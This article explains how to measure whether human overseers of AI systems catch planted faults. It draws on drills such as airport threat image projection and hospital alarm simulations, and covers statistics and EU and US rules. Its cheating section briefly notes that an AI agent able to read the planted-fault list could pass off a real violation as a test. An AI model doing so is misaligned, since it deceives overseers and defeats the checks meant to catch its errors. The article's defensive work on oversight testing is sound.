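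### From a person's presence to "reviewing power"

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference center, for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The seminar adopted the four conditions and discussed how to measure the results. Participants proposed recording overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the time they take to resolve a problem, and how well the AI system performs with and without oversight. That last comparison is the most useful measure because it shows what the overseers add. The seminar's legal group concluded that the law alone cannot determine how much oversight is sufficient, since any threshold involves a value judgment.

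The framework by Gaube and colleagues, from the same seminar, includes a template on which a company writes down who monitors what, how they decide and what they can do about a problem. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system with two overseers, they noticed that each might leave a decision to the other. A company can find gaps like this by filling in the template before it pays for a drill.

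*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes replacing the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". A reviewer has this power if she has the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from her employer needed to judge independently. The suggested measures include the average time per review, the rates of overrides and escalations, and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect.

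Planted errors are the most informative measure because the others are ambiguous. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, reviewers who approve nearly everything may be overseeing an excellent system or may not be reading. A company that plants 60 errors knows how many there were to find. Their paper argues for the idea but reports no trial of it, although airports and hospitals have used similar tests for years.

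### How to plant a fault

1. **Choose the faults.** Someone outside the team picks them from the list of hazards, past incidents and near misses. Some should look normal, like the billing program that ignored refunds.
2. **Make them harmless.** If an overseer approves a planted command to delete a database, a gate blocks it afterwards. A test coordinator keeps a list of the planted faults and ends any that could interfere with real work.
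3. **Use the normal channels.** The robot that clips the shelving appears in the usual camera feed, among the others. If the coordinator phones the operator about "a problem in aisle 9", the drill no longer tests whether she would have noticed it.
4. **Do not announce the time.** Overseers should know that drills take place, but not when.
5. **Record the whole response.** The record should show whether the overseer noticed the fault, whether she understood it, and her full response delay. It should also count the times she stopped harmless work.
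6. **Repeat under bad conditions.** These include nights, the busiest hour and a simulated surge of requests.

Drills can surprise staff without deceiving them if staff know that drills may happen. *In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* describes unannounced drills at four hospitals, on day and night shifts and at weekends. Staff had received written notice that a simulation might happen, and instructions to act as they would in real life. Only the ward's nurse manager knew the room in advance. Each drill began with an ordinary patient call, and the nurse who answered it found a manikin in the bed.

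Counting false interventions matters because an overseer who stops everything will catch every planted fault. Suppose one overseer catches 54 of 60 faults and wrongly stops 20 of 2,000 harmless actions, while another catches 57 and wrongly stops 400. The second catches three more faults but makes 380 more needless stops, which could be worthwhile for a machine that might crush someone but hardly for one that sorts email.

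Choosing how often to plant faults is harder. If 25 overseers each review 400 actions a day and the company plants one fault per 1,000 actions, it will have planted 60 after six days. If it instead matched a real hazard rate of one per 10,000 actions, it would need 60 days to plant the same number. The faster test probably overstates how well people do in ordinary work, because they miss fewer targets when targets are common. A company can avoid this problem by permanently planting faults at the higher rate. The measured catch rate then reflects overseers' ordinary working conditions, and the planted faults help keep them alert.

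To test a surge, the company could replay several hundred recorded requests within five minutes, including one urgent fault, while a separate team handles live requests. It should time the manager as well as the overseers. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes after the surge began. A drill could show in advance how long such a decision takes.

### Projected threats in airport baggage

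Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener makes her decision about the bag, she learns whether she missed an inserted weapon. The airport records her hit rate, the share of inserted weapons she detects.

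In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of projected threats on average. They asked 51 of the screeners to rate 600 of the images for realism. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

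Screeners may therefore learn to spot the fakes. Suppose that they caught every unrealistic image. Their hit rate on the realistic ones would then be

(0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 82%.

The true difference could be smaller, because the study did not compare hit rates on realistic and unrealistic images. Riz à Porta and colleagues concluded that the method still serves its purpose but needs better images.

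Even perfect images would test only part of the screening process. The projected gun is not in the bag, so the hit rate does not measure whether staff would find a real gun when they searched the bag, or stop the passenger from leaving.

### Simulated emergencies on hospital wards

Hospitals can test more of the oversight chain by feeding a false heart rhythm into a real monitor and checking whether staff respond. Between 2010 and 2012, investigators did this in the emergency department of a 719-bed teaching hospital. They marked an empty room as occupied, connected a device that imitated a dangerous rhythm, and gave the staff three minutes to respond. The staff detected the rhythm in one of the first 20 sessions.

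An inspector with a checklist might well have passed the department, because it had a modern monitoring system. The investigators found that two of the system's four computers did not start, and that people sitting near the central screens sometimes silenced alarms without telling anyone. They repaired the equipment, put large displays where nurses worked, adjusted the alarm limits and trained the staff. In another 20 sessions after these changes, the staff detected 11.

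That 55% average combined two very different detection rates. Staff caught eight of ten dangerously fast rhythms but only three of ten dangerously slow ones. If the investigators had simulated only fast rhythms, they would have reported a detection rate of 80%.

The drills may also have overstated the department's usual performance. The investigators ran none between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. and excluded periods when the department had a surge of patients. The first two people to respond to each drill received gift certificates, so staff who knew this had an extra reason to check the monitors.

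A hospital that measures the response times of its monitor watchers and care units separately, as Segall and colleagues did, can tell whether watchers need help noticing an abnormal heart rhythm sooner or reaching a nurse.

### What 54 out of 60 proves

Suppose that the warehouse team stops 54 of 60 planted faults in time. The catch rate in the test is 90%, but the team may have been lucky or unlucky. A standard formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

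[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.9), n is the number of faults (60), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 80% to 95%. With 540 of 600 faults caught, it would run from 87% to 92%.

A company that wants to show that its team catches at least 90% of faults needs a test score above 90%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the team has to catch all of 29 test faults to show this with 95% confidence. If the team misses one, the test needs 46 faults, and if it misses two, 61. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 faults without a miss.

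The total should also come with a breakdown, as in any aggregated report. Suppose the same 60 faults divide like this:

| Shift | Caught | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 39 of 40 | 98% | 87% to over 99% |
| Night | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Both | 54 of 60 | 90% | 80% to 95% |

If misses were equally likely on either shift, the chance of at least five of the six falling at night would be only about 1.3%, so the company should look for a cause. The overall catch rate also depends on how the company divided the planted faults between day and night. It planted a third of them at night, but if half of real hazards occur then, the expected catch rate for real hazards is about 86%.

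The formula assumes that the faults are independent. Showing one operator sixty copies of the same collision would mostly test whether she recognizes that collision.

An interval from these drills covers only the kinds of fault that were planted. If all 60 planted faults were robots hitting things, the result gives no information about wrong stock counts. Suppose unplanted kinds make up a fifth of real hazards, and the team catches exactly 90% of the rest. Its overall rate could then be anywhere from 72%, if it catches none of the unplanted kinds, to 92%, if it catches all of them. More drills of the same kind would not narrow that range. The company can narrow it by reviewing every real hazard it later learns of from customers or accidents, and adding any new kind to the tests.

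### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes its requirement that oversight measures be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but many coding agents fall outside the category. Article 14 also does not apply directly to robotaxis, which come under EU vehicle approval law.

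The act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to start dates of December 2, 2027 for such uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Such a delay becomes binding only through an amending law, so a company should confirm its date in the published text of the act.

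Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Its closest thing to a numerical requirement is that at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but only an experiment can show how often she presses the button when she should.

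*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), comes closer to recommending such experiments. It suggests "awareness checkpoints", including simulated anomalies, and gives threat image projection as an example. It also recommends regular outside audits of how much overseers rely on the system. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a program's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to investigate, but a catch rate can't be calculated from it without knowing how many of the assessments were wrong. The document is guidance and expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it doesn't require anyone to run a test.

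US rules on remote assistance deal mainly with communication, training and reporting. California requires companies that test driverless cars to train their remote operators and keep a communication link to each car. Starting in July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, also requires companies to give emergency crews a dedicated phone line and a way to speak to remote staff through the car. After the blackout, a San Francisco official cited a 30-second limit, which covers how fast staff answer the phone but not whether their advice is good.

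Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe. Drill results would be good evidence for a safety case, but neither the bill nor the rules above would require remote staff to catch a minimum share of hazards.

Under EU regulation, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues. A regulator could not copy that minimum for robotaxis or AI agents, whose hazards vary much more than the contents of suitcases, but it could require each company to measure how often its human overseers catch stated kinds of hazard and publish the result with the number of tests.

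### Cost and cheating

Fault drills take staff time that a small company may find hard to spare. If each fault takes two hours to prepare and 15 minutes to run and review, 60 faults take 135 hours. Drills also take overseers' attention from real events.

But it takes far fewer tests to discover that oversight is badly broken. A team that catches 90% of faults would miss five or more out of ten planted ones less than 0.2% of the time, so a company that sees such a result after ten drills can stop testing and start fixing the oversight. The hospital needed only 20 sessions to learn that its monitoring system hardly worked. Larger tests make sense where a missed hazard could kill someone, or where a company cites its overseers to justify giving a machine more freedom.

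Managers may also cheat by choosing easy faults or telling the team when to expect them. Having an outsider choose the faults and their timing prevents this. Overseers may cheat by looking for signs of a drill instead of signs of danger, so the company can ask them afterwards which events they recognized as drills and replace those faults. It should keep the list of planted faults where the AI system cannot read it, because an agent with access could present a real violation as a test. For the same reason, overseers should treat every event as real, even if they suspect a drill.

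Punishing people for individual results makes cheating more likely and is often unfair. If each overseer is tested on 20 faults and has to retrain after missing four or more, about 13% of overseers who catch 90% of faults in the long run will have to retrain because of bad luck. A company can instead respond to a low score by testing that person more and checking their workload, screen and shifts. Scores for the whole team are based on more faults, so they are a better guide to how much autonomy to give the machines.
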